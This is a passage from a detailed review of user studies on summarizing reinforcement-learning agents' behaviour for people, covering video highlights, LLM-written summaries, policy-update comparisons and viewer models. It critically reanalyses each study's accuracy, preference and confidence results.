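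Gajcin and colleagues tested this filter on simulated cars that could merge behind another vehicle or in front of it. When they compared a cautious agent with one that put the most weight on making progress, 927 of 2,756 disagreements passed the filter. They also compared pairs of agents with identical rewards, and fully trained agents with barely trained ones. None of the thousands of disagreements in those comparisons passed, which is correct because the agents did not differ in preference.

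The researchers did not run a user study, so we don't yet know whether the filter helps people. Their explanations were sentences about which agent preferred larger or smaller values of position, speed and steering angle, which would mean little to most viewers. Video clips chosen with the filter might have helped participants answer the trait questions, but neither group of researchers tried this.

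### Judging whether an update made an agent better

People who correct an agent's behavior also have to compare the policy before the correction with the one after it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how to show people what an update has changed. In their game, an agent moves around a small grid and picks up colored balls. It gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants knew these rules and practiced the game themselves.

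Each participant then went through five rounds with an agent. They watched it play on one board, the feedback board, and marked the actions they would have chosen instead. As an update, the system offered them the ready-made policy that agreed most often with their corrections so far. The ready-made policies had been trained on different preferences, so an update could make the agent worse, and the researchers told participants this. Except in the control group, people then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

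The researchers recruited 308 people through the website Prolific and analyzed the results of 280. The groups differed in what they saw after each update.

| Group | What people saw after an update | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | A text notice, after which the system adopted the update | 69 |
| Same board | Both policies on the feedback board | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
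| Contrast board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Solomon and colleagues scored people's choices by which policy did better on the feedback board and, separately, by which did better on average across 18 boards. By the 18-board average, the contrast-board group chose the better policy more often than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). The comparison with the random-board group is more informative for policy summaries because the contrast-board and random-board groups both saw two policies side by side on a board other than the one they had given feedback on. The contrast-board group's advantage must therefore come from how the system chose the board.

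The same-board group did best when only the feedback board counted. The table shows how often people in two of the groups chose correctly.

| Type of update | Basis for the right choice | Same board | Contrast board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made the agent better | Feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Made the agent worse | Average of 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People in the same-board group accepted 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall, though many of them may have correctly judged what they saw. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board, where people had given their corrections, but only 65% improved it on average across the 18 boards. At least 9% of updates therefore helped on the feedback board but not overall, which people could not have discovered by watching that board again.

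The p-values for these choices probably overstate the evidence. The published test statistics are too large for tests that count each participant once, so the researchers must have counted every decision separately, although decisions by the same person are not independent. This matters little for the largest differences, but more for the same-board group's advantage over the contrast-board group on the feedback board, where the p-value was 0.04.

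A more serious limitation is that the system chose the contrast board using the same scoring rules that defined the right answer. It scored both policies with those rules, then showed people the board where the scores differed most. A system that already had a user's preferences in this form could reject bad updates itself. In practice, people correct an agent because nobody has written their preferences down as a scoring rule. DISAGREEMENTS doesn't need such a rule because it uses the agents' own Q-values, but those can be wrong or reflect goals that the user doesn't share.

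After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent should play one more round for a bonus that depended on the score. More people in the contrast-board group let the agent play than in the random-board group (p = 0.02). The differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were marginal, and all three tests were one-sided. In the contrast-board group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006), which suggests that they trusted the agent when its skill justified it. The other groups showed no such difference.

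Participants also compared the agent's skill with their own on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal skill. The average was 3.64 in the contrast-board group, 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the control group. The contrast-board group's higher rating may be accurate, at least compared with the control group, because its participants ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points across the 18 boards, compared with 8.11 in the control group.

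Satisfaction with the demonstrations didn't reflect the differences in accuracy. It averaged 4.98 in the same-board group, 4.90 in the contrast-board group and 4.61 in the random-board group, and none of the differences were significant. The same-board group did give a higher average rating than the contrast-board group (5.06 and 4.55, p = 0.042) to the statement that the explanations showed how the participant's feedback had changed the agent. Their higher rating makes sense because replaying the feedback board shows the effect of a correction most directly. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing people both the feedback board, to show what their feedback changed, and the contrast board, to show whether the agent got better overall, but they did not test this combination.

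## Written summaries compared with video highlights

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's written descriptions of agents with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video clips. Three quarters of participants preferred the written descriptions, but these did not make participants significantly better at recognizing the agents. This is nearly the opposite of the result for DISAGREEMENTS videos, which helped people choose between agents but were not much better liked.

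The method is called SySLLM, short for Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models. The researchers posted a first version of the study in March 2025 and published the final one at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in May 2026.

### How SySLLM produces a summary

The user study took place in Unlock, a small grid world from a collection called MiniGrid. The agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door within 70 steps, and it earns more reward for doing so quickly. Participants had to tell three agents apart:

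| Agent | What it can see | Success rate | Average steps per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | 7 × 7 squares | 93% | 20 |
| Short-sighted | 3 × 3 squares | 77% | 44 |
| Random | Chooses actions at random | 0% | 70 |

SySLLM summarizes an agent in five steps:

1. Record 50 games.
2. Turn every step of every game into text, using hand-written rules. One entry might state that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and that its next action is "move forward". Each entry also gives the reward so far.
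3. Put all the entries into a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, with a description of the game and instructions to write a concise summary for people without technical knowledge.
4. Have the model answer the same prompt ten times, which gives ten different summaries.
5. Pick one of the ten by its distance from their average meaning.

The last step relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If φ(T_i) is the vector for summary T_i and there are K summaries, their average is

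c = (1/K) Σ_i φ(T_i),

and the distance of each summary from that average is

d_i = ‖φ(T_i) − c‖.

SySLLM ranks the ten summaries by this distance and keeps the fifth closest. Admoni and colleagues use the fifth as a compromise, because summaries near the average tend to consist of general statements, while those far from it contain more details about particular situations.

The paper describes the result as a consensus, but this step selects one of the ten summaries rather than combining them. Distance from the average measures how typical a summary is, not how accurate it is. If GPT-4 Turbo makes the same mistake in most of its ten attempts, the selected summary will probably contain it too.

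The researchers also tested SySLLM on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The records of longer games don't fit into one prompt, so the language model first summarized each game separately and then summarized those summaries.

SySLLM got some help from its prompt that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did not get. The prompt included instructions to work out the agent's field of vision and comment on how random its actions were, which are the two ways the three Unlock agents differ. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know which traits to ask about.

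### Checking the summaries against experts

To check how accurate the language model's summaries were, the researchers had six graduate students who do research on reinforcement learning write their own. Three students assessed each agent, working from a 120-second video and much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving 1 point for a full match, half a point for a partial match and nothing otherwise.

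Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the SySLLM summary, with partial matches counted as half. If an expert made ten claims, and the summary fully matched seven and partly matched three, recall would be (7 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.85. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted. To measure it, the researchers showed the experts any SySLLM claims they had not made themselves and asked whether they agreed.

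Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839, but recall was below 0.8 for three agents and precision for two. Admoni and colleagues conclude that both were consistently above 0.8, which is true only of the averages.

The goal-directed Unlock agent, one of the three that participants in the user study had to recognize, had the lowest recall, 0.687. The experts disagreed a lot about this agent, with individual scores from 0.50 to 0.917. They did not assess the random Unlock agent. So of the three, only the short-sighted agent had a summary that scored above 0.8 on both measures.

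The researchers take the precision score to mean that the model rarely invented things. A summary of 13 claims with average precision would still lose about two points, either from two rejected claims or from four partly correct ones. For example, every expert rejected GPT-4 Turbo's claim that an agent that had to find its way past walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The captions list what is near the agent at every step, and the model may have described this as something the agent was doing.

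Experts who have seen two minutes of play can't catch every mistake in a summary of 50 games. The full summary of the goal-directed agent, printed in the paper's appendix, has at least one clear error. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it had analyzed 70 episodes, but the researchers had recorded 50. The prompt gives 70 as the limit on steps per game.

A second problem in the same text matters more for the user study. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the behavior of the agent with the wide view "suggests a limited perception range" and that a wider field of vision might improve it. The summary of the short-sighted agent makes nearly the same claim, that it reacts only to nearby objects. If participants read this version, they got a misleading clue about the trait that separates the two agents.

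The experts' agreement with SySLLM may also be partly due to the shared instructions, which told both the experts and the model what to look for. The researchers report that experts gave identical scores 70% of the time and that their agreement was 0.72 after correcting for chance. Correcting for chance can only lower the raw figure, so one of the two figures is wrong or measures something else.

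The participants were judging what GPT-4 Turbo wrote. It is an old model, and a current one might well make fewer such mistakes.

### Preference and identification side by side

The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific and kept 192 after excluding those who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. Everyone learned the rules of Unlock, passed a quiz and then did two tasks.

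In the first task, participants watched a 120-second video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent playing complete games. They then saw a written summary and video highlights of that agent, and half of them saw the text first. They rated each summary on eight seven-point scales adapted from the satisfaction questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, then said which one better reflected the agent's policy and by how much.

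In the second task, participants used only the format they had seen first. For each of the three agents, they got a summary and had to choose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They also rated their confidence. They were paid £3.75 and could earn a £1 bonus for answering correctly.

| Measure | Result | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
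| Which summary is better | 75.5% chose text | Yes |
| By how much (1 to 7, 4 = neutral) | 5.97 in favor of text | Yes |
| Eight rating scales | Text higher on all eight | Yes (t = 13.99) |
| Identifying the goal-directed agent | Odds ratio 0.58 | No (p = 0.31) |
| Identifying the random agent | Odds ratio 0.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Identifying the short-sighted agent | Odds ratio 1.39 | No (p = 0.39) |
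| Confidence, goal-directed agent | About equal | No (p = 0.54) |
| Confidence, random agent | About equal | No (p = 0.58) |
| Confidence, short-sighted agent | Higher with text | Yes (p = 0.0008) |

The preference is large. With 192 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 75.5% figure runs from about 69% to 82%. The t statistic for the rating scales implies that the average margin in favor of text was about one standard deviation of that margin across people. The eight scales are not eight separate findings, though, because someone who likes a summary will probably rate it highly on all of them, including clarity, understandability, usefulness and preference itself.

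The average of 5.97 out of 7 is surprisingly high given that a quarter of participants did not choose text. If those participants answered 4 or below, the reported average and standard deviation (1.44) imply that they averaged at least about 3.5, close to neutral, and that everyone else averaged at least 6.6, close to the top of the scale. That is possible, but the two questions may also have measured slightly different things.

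Participants also rated the written summaries higher than the video highlights for accuracy, but the text gave them no clear advantage when they had to use it.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Admoni and colleagues write in their introduction that users preferred the written summaries "while performing equally well or better" at identifying agents. Their abstract mentions only the preference, which is the safer claim because the study was too small to show that people did equally well.

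The odds ratios and test statistics allow rough estimates of how often people were right. The table assumes a standard small-sample correction and 96 people per group. It also assumes that the odds ratios divide the odds with text by the odds with video, the order the researchers used when comparing confidence.

| Agent | Correct with text | Correct with video | Difference in points (95% interval) | Gap the study had an 80% chance of detecting |
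| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | 84% | 90% | −6 (−15 to +3) | 14 points |
| Random | 53% | 60% | −7 (−21 to +7) | 20 points |
| Short-sighted | 76% | 69% | +7 (−6 to +19) | 18 points |

These numbers are approximate. For the random agent, 40% with text and 47% with video would fit the statistics just as well. If the researchers did not apply the correction, all the rates would be higher and the differences would shrink to 4 or 5 percentage points. If the odds ratios compare the two formats in the opposite order, the text and video columns swap.

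The last column comes from a standard formula for comparing two groups of n people with average accuracy p:

gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

With 96 people per group and 70% accuracy, roughly the average over the three questions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 × √(0.42 / 96), or about 18 percentage points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. If highlights really raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, most studies of this size would find no significant difference.

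The interval for the random agent is compatible with text being anywhere from 21 points worse than video to 7 points better. On this reading of the odds ratios, video was ahead on two of the three questions, so "equally well or better" is a generous description even of the raw results.

Testing all three questions together would have been more informative. On the estimates above, text was about 2 points behind video on average, with an interval from roughly −9 to +5 if each person's three answers were independent. They probably weren't, so the real interval is likely somewhat wider. The combined result still suggests that neither format had a very large advantage overall, which the separate tests can't show. About 360 people per group would be needed to establish that two formats are within 10 points of each other on a single question.

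The preference question was also a more sensitive test than the identification questions. All 192 people compared both formats directly, so the study had a good chance of detecting a split as mild as 60 to 40. For identification, the study compared two separate groups on answers that were either right or wrong, and any difference had to be large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation between people. Some of the contrast between an overwhelming preference and no detectable benefit in identification therefore comes from the design.

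### Text that interprets the behavior

Participants who preferred the text often said that it explained the agent's behavior. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another complained that the video leaves you to interpret what the agent is doing, so you don't know the cause when it starts to go wrong. Admoni and colleagues developed SySLLM because they, too, think video summaries leave too much of the interpretation to the viewer.

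But GPT-4 Turbo's summaries are also interpretations. The model had no access to the agent's neural network, only to captions of what was in view and what the agent did next. Its explanation of a turn is therefore an inference from behavior, much like that of a person watching the video. It drew on far more games than the viewer, which helps in spotting habits, but it had no special information about their causes.

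Some participants seem to have missed that the text is a language model's description of the agent's behavior. One called the information in the text "objective" and their own reading of the video subjective. Another was pleased to have learned about the "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to turn right on hitting a wall. The agent has no such code. The language model saw a pattern in the short-sighted agent's behavior and described it as a right-wall method.

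The participant who called the text objective also praised it for describing "information that isn't visible in the video". That is a fair reason to want a text, since a few clips can't show how often an agent succeeds over 50 games. But it also calls for caution, because people can't check a claim about something they haven't seen. A video summary shows only things that happened, though it can still mislead by omission, as the opening clips did in the 2018 Pacman study.

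*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni's (2026) outline of her doctoral research, raises this concern about language in general. She warns that fluent explanations may give people "a false sense of understanding", and that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it matches what the agent does. However, she describes the SySLLM study by citing the agreement with experts and the users' preference, and omits the identification test, the part most relevant to users' understanding.

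The confidence ratings offer a little evidence on whether text makes people overconfident. On the short-sighted agent, people given text were about half a standard deviation more confident than those given video, too large a difference to attribute to having run three tests. They were probably more accurate on that question too, by an estimated 7 points, though this could easily be chance. Their confidence may have been justified, because a viewer can check a claim like "follows the right-hand wall" against a 20-second clip, and someone who finds a clip that fits has good reason to feel sure. On the other two agents, confidence was about the same with either format, so the study gives no sign that text makes people overconfident in general.

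Participants in the first task may have preferred text partly because they had just watched two minutes of complete games when they saw the two summaries. The highlight reel gave them more footage of an agent they had already watched, while the text gave them something new. Summaries are meant to replace watching the agent, and people who used them that way might value the clips more, but nobody has tested this.

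The quality of the highlights is also unclear. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV normally selects moments using Q-values, but the trained Unlock agents learned with PPO, which estimates how good each situation is and learns a probability for each action, without estimating Q-values. The random agent learned nothing, so the researchers must have used some substitute to score the importance of its moments, and it is hard to say what an important moment would be for an agent that acts at random. Each summary had 20 highlights with a context of only five steps, so viewers saw many short fragments. Longer clips might have made the agents' habits easier to follow.

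Admoni and colleagues suggest combining text and video in future work. If each claim came with a few clips of the behavior it describes, people could read the interpretation they like and check it against the behavior. But users may not enjoy the combination. In the driving experiments by Amitai, Septon and Amir, about half of the participants ranked videos with bars last, even though that format produced the highest accuracy.

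### How much the identification test could show

Participants had to tell apart three agents of very different ability. One usually opens the door in about 20 steps, one takes more than twice as long and often fails, and one never succeeds. A participant could do well by judging from the summary whether the agent was good, mediocre or hopeless, and then looking for a matching video. The written summaries make this even easier by giving figures such as 15 to 25 steps per game. As in the 2018 Pacman experiments, the agents differed in skill and not in goals, so the test can't show whether people understood an agent's goals.

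There were only three agents, so the two wrong videos in each question presumably showed the other two. Anyone who recognized two of the agents could then identify the third by elimination, even if its summary didn't help. This would tend to bring the two groups' scores closer together.

Before the identification test, every participant had also watched either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent for two minutes and had seen both a text summary and a highlight video of it. Participants in the text group could therefore recognize that agent from footage they remembered, including highlights that their group was not meant to use. This also makes a difference between the formats harder to detect.

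Only the random agent was new to everyone, so it gives the cleanest of the three comparisons. It also seems to have been the hardest to identify, although random behavior should stand out. In 20 seconds, an agent that turns on the spot and drops a key may look like a poor player, such as the short-sighted agent, which fails nearly a quarter of the time. No expert checked the random agent's summary, and the estimates for this agent are the least certain.

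A more demanding test would use agents with similar success rates but different habits, for example two that both open the door in about 20 steps but search the room in different ways. Participants couldn't tell these agents apart by skill, so they would have to rely on the summary's description or depiction of each agent's strategy. The test would also show when a written summary describes two agents in nearly the same words, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it wrote about the field of vision of the goal-directed and short-sighted agents.

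## Predicting what an agent will do next

People can often match a summary to a video, or choose the better of two agents, by judging skill alone. To predict what an agent will do in a situation that no clip has shown, they have to generalize from a few examples. HIGHLIGHTS does not model how viewers do this. Other methods assume that people generalize in a particular way and choose the examples from which such a person would best reconstruct the policy.

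Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this as an optimization problem. From all the recorded pairs of a state and the agent's action in it, pick a set T of k pairs that achieves

max_T ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy this modeled viewer would expect after seeing T, and π* is the agent's real policy. ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for example by the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action. HIGHLIGHTS needs only the agent's Q-values, but these summaries also need M and can be poor if M is wrong.

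### Inferring rewards or copying actions

One assumption is that viewers do inverse reinforcement learning, meaning that they infer the agent's reward function from its behavior, then predict its next moves by working out what would earn the most reward. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) illustrates this with a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every action and 3 for driving through mud. In the first clip, the robot takes two extra actions to get around a patch of mud, so the viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. In the second, the detour would take four extra actions and the robot drives straight through, so the penalty is at most 4. The viewer can then predict that the robot will avoid mud when the detour takes two extra actions and cross it when the detour takes four, even on maps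 that look nothing like those in the clips.

The other assumption is that viewers do imitation learning. They look for the most similar state in the summary and expect the same action, without considering what the agent wants. After the first clip, such a viewer would expect the agent to go around any patch of mud, however long the detour. *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, a set of talk slides by Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, suggests where each approach comes naturally. Someone watching Pacman can guess that pellets and ghosts affect the reward. For a simulated HIV treatment, the slides show only question marks for the reward function, but a viewer can still notice which kinds of patients get treatment A.

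Lage and colleagues use a different algorithm for each assumption. For viewers who infer rewards, they look for the smallest set of trajectories that rules out every reward function leading to a different policy. For viewers who copy the agent's actions, they add states to the summary one at a time, choosing the state that most reduces the modeled viewer's errors on the remaining states.

### Choosing scenes that reveal a car's priorities

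Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) assumed in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that viewers infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway with one other car, and its reward function weighs five things, including its distance from the other car and how sharply it accelerates. Viewers learn little about these priorities from a clip of the car changing into an empty lane. They learn much more when it speeds up to merge in front of the other car, though it could have braked and merged behind.

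The algorithm searches 21,216 possible scenes and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the modeled viewer's belief in the true reward weights, up to ten scenes. The viewer starts with many candidate sets of weights, θ, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | clips) ∝ P(θ) × P(clip₁ | θ) × P(clip₂ | θ) × …

A viewer who reasoned perfectly would set P(clip | θ) to 0 whenever the car's path was not exactly the best one under θ. For this viewer, the algorithm stops after a single clip, because every wrong θ would have produced a different path. Real people can't see very small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five less strict models of the viewer. In the most successful one, the viewer discards θ only if the best path under θ is more than a certain physical distance from the path in the clip.

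In the main experiment, 161 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw the clips chosen under one of these six models. For each of six new scenes, they then picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated from 1 to 7 how well each path matched. Huang and colleagues combined the two answers into one score. A right choice scored the person's confidence, and a wrong choice scored the negative of that confidence, down to -7.

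This scoring penalizes misplaced confidence, but the paper reports only a single score combining accuracy and confidence, so readers can't compare how often each group was right, which is the comparison of most interest here. A group could score higher because its members were right more often or because they were more confident when they were right. The paper has no ratings of preference or satisfaction.

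People scored higher with clips from the best forgiving model than with the single clip for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked that model as the best of five after seeing the results, which makes the comparison less convincing, and people did little better with clips from most of the other four than with the single clip. Scores with the best model's clips were also not significantly higher than with eight randomly chosen scenes (p = 0.23).

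The reason may be that many participants expected the car to repeat the maneuvers they had seen. Those who had seen it merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to assume it would always merge in front. They did worse on scenes where it merged behind than people who had seen neither maneuver. Someone who had inferred the car's priorities would know that the choice depends on the other car's position and speed.

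Huang and colleagues responded by adding clips until the summary covered the car's different maneuvers. The best model's clips then beat random scenes (p = 0.049), while random scenes chosen for the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). Both results are weak, and the first would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons, as the researchers acknowledge. They also report a marginal overall benefit from coverage (p = 0.07), but the F statistic they give for it, 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

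### Which approach people use

Lage and colleagues tested both assumptions on 147 people, also from Mechanical Turk. In one task, an agent treats simulated HIV patients. Six bars show a patient's blood measurements, and the agent gives one of two drugs, both or neither. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. In the other task, an agent moves around a grid of colored tiles, and each color gives a different reward.

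Each participant saw one summary of one agent and predicted its action in nine new states. The summaries contained 12 states for HIV and 24 for the grid, and stayed on screen throughout. The researchers picked summaries and test states on which a simulated viewer did well with the matching type of summary and badly with the other. The table compares people with those simulated viewers.

| Task and summary | Simulated viewer who copies | Simulated viewer who infers rewards | People | Chance |
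| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV, summary for copying | 67% | 33% | 45% | 25% |
| HIV, summary for inferring rewards | 33% | 78% | 33% | 25% |
| Grid, summary for copying | 78% | 22% | 38% | 20% |
| Grid, summary for inferring rewards | 11% | 100% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, people answered about one more question in nine correctly with the summary for copying (p < 0.001). In the grid task, the type of summary made no significant difference.

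Lage and colleagues asked participants afterward how they had made their predictions. One researcher sorted the answers and a second checked them. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying, for example by looking for the patient with the most similar bars, and only one described anything like inferring a reward. These answers fit the accuracy result. Another possible reason for that result is that the summary for copying showed 12 separate patient states, while the other summary showed four runs of three consecutive states. Consecutive states tend to look alike, so the other summary may have given people fewer distinct cases to compare.

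In the grid task, 27% of participants described a goal, typically that the agent was heading for the nearest blue square, and 15% described copying. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Participants who described a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described copying. The overall averages imply that the vague group also got about 27% right, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

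A minority who had worked out the agent's goal could predict its actions fairly well, while almost everyone else could barely predict them. The type of summary did not determine who was in that minority. According to the paper's appendix, 8 of the 20 people who described a goal had seen the summary designed for copying. The gap in accuracy doesn't prove that looking for goals is the better method, though, because people who looked for a goal and failed to find one would probably have given a vague answer.

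The simulated viewers also used information differently from people. Some participants in the HIV task compared the overall shapes of the bar charts. In the grid task, some thought the agent wanted to reach the middle of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that only color mattered. A summary can therefore be based on the right general approach but the wrong assumptions about what people will notice.

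Lage and colleagues report only accuracy data, with no ratings of difficulty, confidence or preference, so their study can't show whether people would have preferred the summary that helped them more in the HIV task.

A designer who doesn't know how viewers will reason might look for a summary that suits both approaches. In simulations, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that some summaries of the HIV and Pacman agents held up better than others when the viewer didn't reason as expected, but it found no such summaries for the grid.

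### Predictions about unfamiliar places

Copying is especially risky when the new situation is unlike any in the summary. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent in a small world of four connected rooms, always starting it in the same room. The agent learned to reach its goal from there but usually failed when it started in a different room. Participants had to predict its behavior from these unfamiliar starting points.

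Each participant first saw ten clips of one of three kinds: random clips, "critical states", or counterfactual trajectories. Critical states are moments at which the agent strongly favored one action, an idea similar to HIGHLIGHTS. To make the counterfactual trajectories, the researchers had a separate program steer the agent to a place it wouldn't normally visit, then returned control to the agent and recorded what it did.

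| Clips | Picked the agent's real behavior from three videos (chance 33%) | Predicted whether it would succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |

In the first test, people who saw the random clips or the critical states scored far below chance. Both summaries showed the agent doing well from its usual starting room, so people presumably picked the wrong video that showed an agent always succeeding. The counterfactual clips removed this false impression, but people who saw them were only about as accurate as guessing. Each group had just ten people, but the differences are large enough to be significant.

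The second test used two agents that could each succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group. Frost and colleagues report only accuracy. Ratings of the clips would also have been useful, because people whose clips had misled them so badly might well have felt that they understood the agent.

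### When people also rated what they saw

In a 2022 study, Lee and colleagues recorded both predictions and opinions. They told participants which features, such as mud, earned or lost reward, but not how much each was worth. Participants watched five to seven clips of a robot in each of three small worlds, then traced the path they expected it to take on new maps. The researchers analyzed results from 212 people.

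They compared two ways of choosing clips. The standard method compares the robot's path with paths that differ from it by one action. The new method keeps a running estimate of what the viewer believes and chooses clips in which the robot does something the viewer would not expect, such as driving through the mud in the second clip of the earlier example.

The new method raised accuracy from 37% to 44% on the hardest maps but lowered it from 90% to 83% on the easiest. It had no significant effect overall. Participants rated the two sets of clips about equally informative (p = 0.08) but said the new method's clips took more mental effort. A researcher who relied on the effort rating alone might have rejected clips that were better for difficult predictions.

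People were also less confident on harder maps (the correlation between confidence and difficulty was −0.36), so they had some sense of which predictions were risky. This is more encouraging for confidence ratings than the results of the 2018 Pacman experiments, but those experiments tested a different question. Lee and colleagues did not report whether confidence differed between the two sets of clips.

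A later study, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), used the summary as a lesson for three groups of 68 people. The first group only watched clips. The second also took short tests and saw the right answer after a mistake. The third received further clips and tests on whatever they had got wrong. The typical number of clips and tests combined was the same for all three groups.

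The researchers measured errors by regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the robot's own. Average regret was 0.42 with clips alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full lesson. Only the 43% reduction from clips alone to the full lesson was significant (p = 0.027). However, the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how well they understood the robot, how much each step had helped, or how usable the teaching was overall.

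On the harder of the two tasks, the group with tests and corrections rated the teaching as less usable than the group that only watched clips did (2.64 versus 3.21 out of 5). Lee and colleagues suggest that learning that you are wrong without getting more help may be frustrating. Clips alone never reveal a misunderstanding, which may make them more pleasant to use.

The same people did notice which task was harder. They rated their understanding at 3.90 for the easier task and 3.34 for the harder one, where their regret was also higher. Everyone did both tasks but experienced only one form of teaching, so they could compare the tasks but not the forms of teaching.

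*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reused these lessons and looked more closely at how people reason. Some of the 39 participants had to explain their predictions in writing, and some also had to correct a wrong path first. Neither task significantly changed participants' accuracy, sense of having learned something or reported effort. With 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could have detected only large differences.

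Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, and only 2 mostly copied earlier examples. The reward reasoners generally made the best predictions. Narayan concludes that inverse reinforcement learning is a realistic model of viewers. However, the HIV task produced nearly the opposite pattern. The lessons may explain the difference, because they present one tradeoff at a time, such as mud against extra steps, which encourages people to think about rewards. One participant in the HIV task was "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)" and would have had trouble inferring a reward from the bars.

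### Better answers without better ratings

People who see only one kind of summary may not realize what the other kind offers, but *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a similar mismatch among people who had tried both. It studied teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, for example while rescuing victims and fighting fires.

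The baseline summary showed a separate flowchart for each robot, with that robot's most likely series of tasks highlighted. This can mislead people about what the team is most likely to do. Suppose robot 1 does task A and robot 2 does task B in 40% of runs. In another 30%, robot 1 does C and robot 2 does A, and in the last 30%, robot 1 does C and robot 2 does B. The flowcharts would highlight C for robot 1 and B for robot 2, but the team's most common plan is for robot 1 to do A and robot 2 to do B.

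The new summary instead described the three most common plans for the whole team. For each plan, a table showed which robots did which tasks, and a list of rules stated which tasks had to come before others. The researchers derived the rules from a Hasse diagram, a graph with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones and no arrows between tasks whose order isn't fixed.

Twenty people answered six questions with each of the two summaries. They had to say whether certain robots could do a task, which robots were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. The questions tested whether people understood the team's plans, not whether they could predict an action in a new state.

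| Measure | Flowcharts | New summary | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers (out of 6) | 3.1 | 4.25 | Yes (p ≤ 0.01) |
| Rating of completeness | Lower | Slightly higher | Yes (p ≤ 0.04) |
| Ratings of understanding, satisfaction, detail, actionability, reliability and trustworthiness | Similar | Similar | No |

Even the completeness result is weak, because there is a fair chance that one of seven ratings will reach p = 0.04 by luck. The researchers suggest that participants may have rated the flowcharts well because they were used to flowcharts, even though the flowcharts made it harder to see how the robots worked together. The researchers did not ask participants how familiar they were with either layout.

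Participants knew how many questions they had answered correctly with each summary when they rated it, so not knowing their results can't explain why their ratings stayed so close. A study of 20 people could easily miss a modest preference, but it was large enough to show the gain in accuracy.

The same researchers ran a second study, with 21 people, that did test prediction. Participants read short explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, or what they do next. The new explanations included conditions and tasks that might matter as well as those that certainly did, while the baseline explanations left out the uncertain ones. With the new explanations, people predicted the robots' behavior much more accurately on all three kinds of question. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales.

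Both explanations in the second study were in words, so familiarity with a layout could not have favored the baseline. This is consistent with the researchers' account of the first study. But relative to the variation between people, the gains in accuracy were also two to three times as large as in the first study, and people may notice a benefit of that size in any format.

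## Where ratings and accuracy agree, where they part, and why

The table covers comparisons in which researchers both tested people and asked what they thought of the summaries. Each row names the summary under test first and the alternative second. "Higher" means the summary under test did better by a statistically significant margin, "same" means no significant difference, and a dash marks a missing confidence result.

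| Pattern | Summaries compared | Test | Participants | Accuracy | Preference or satisfaction | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
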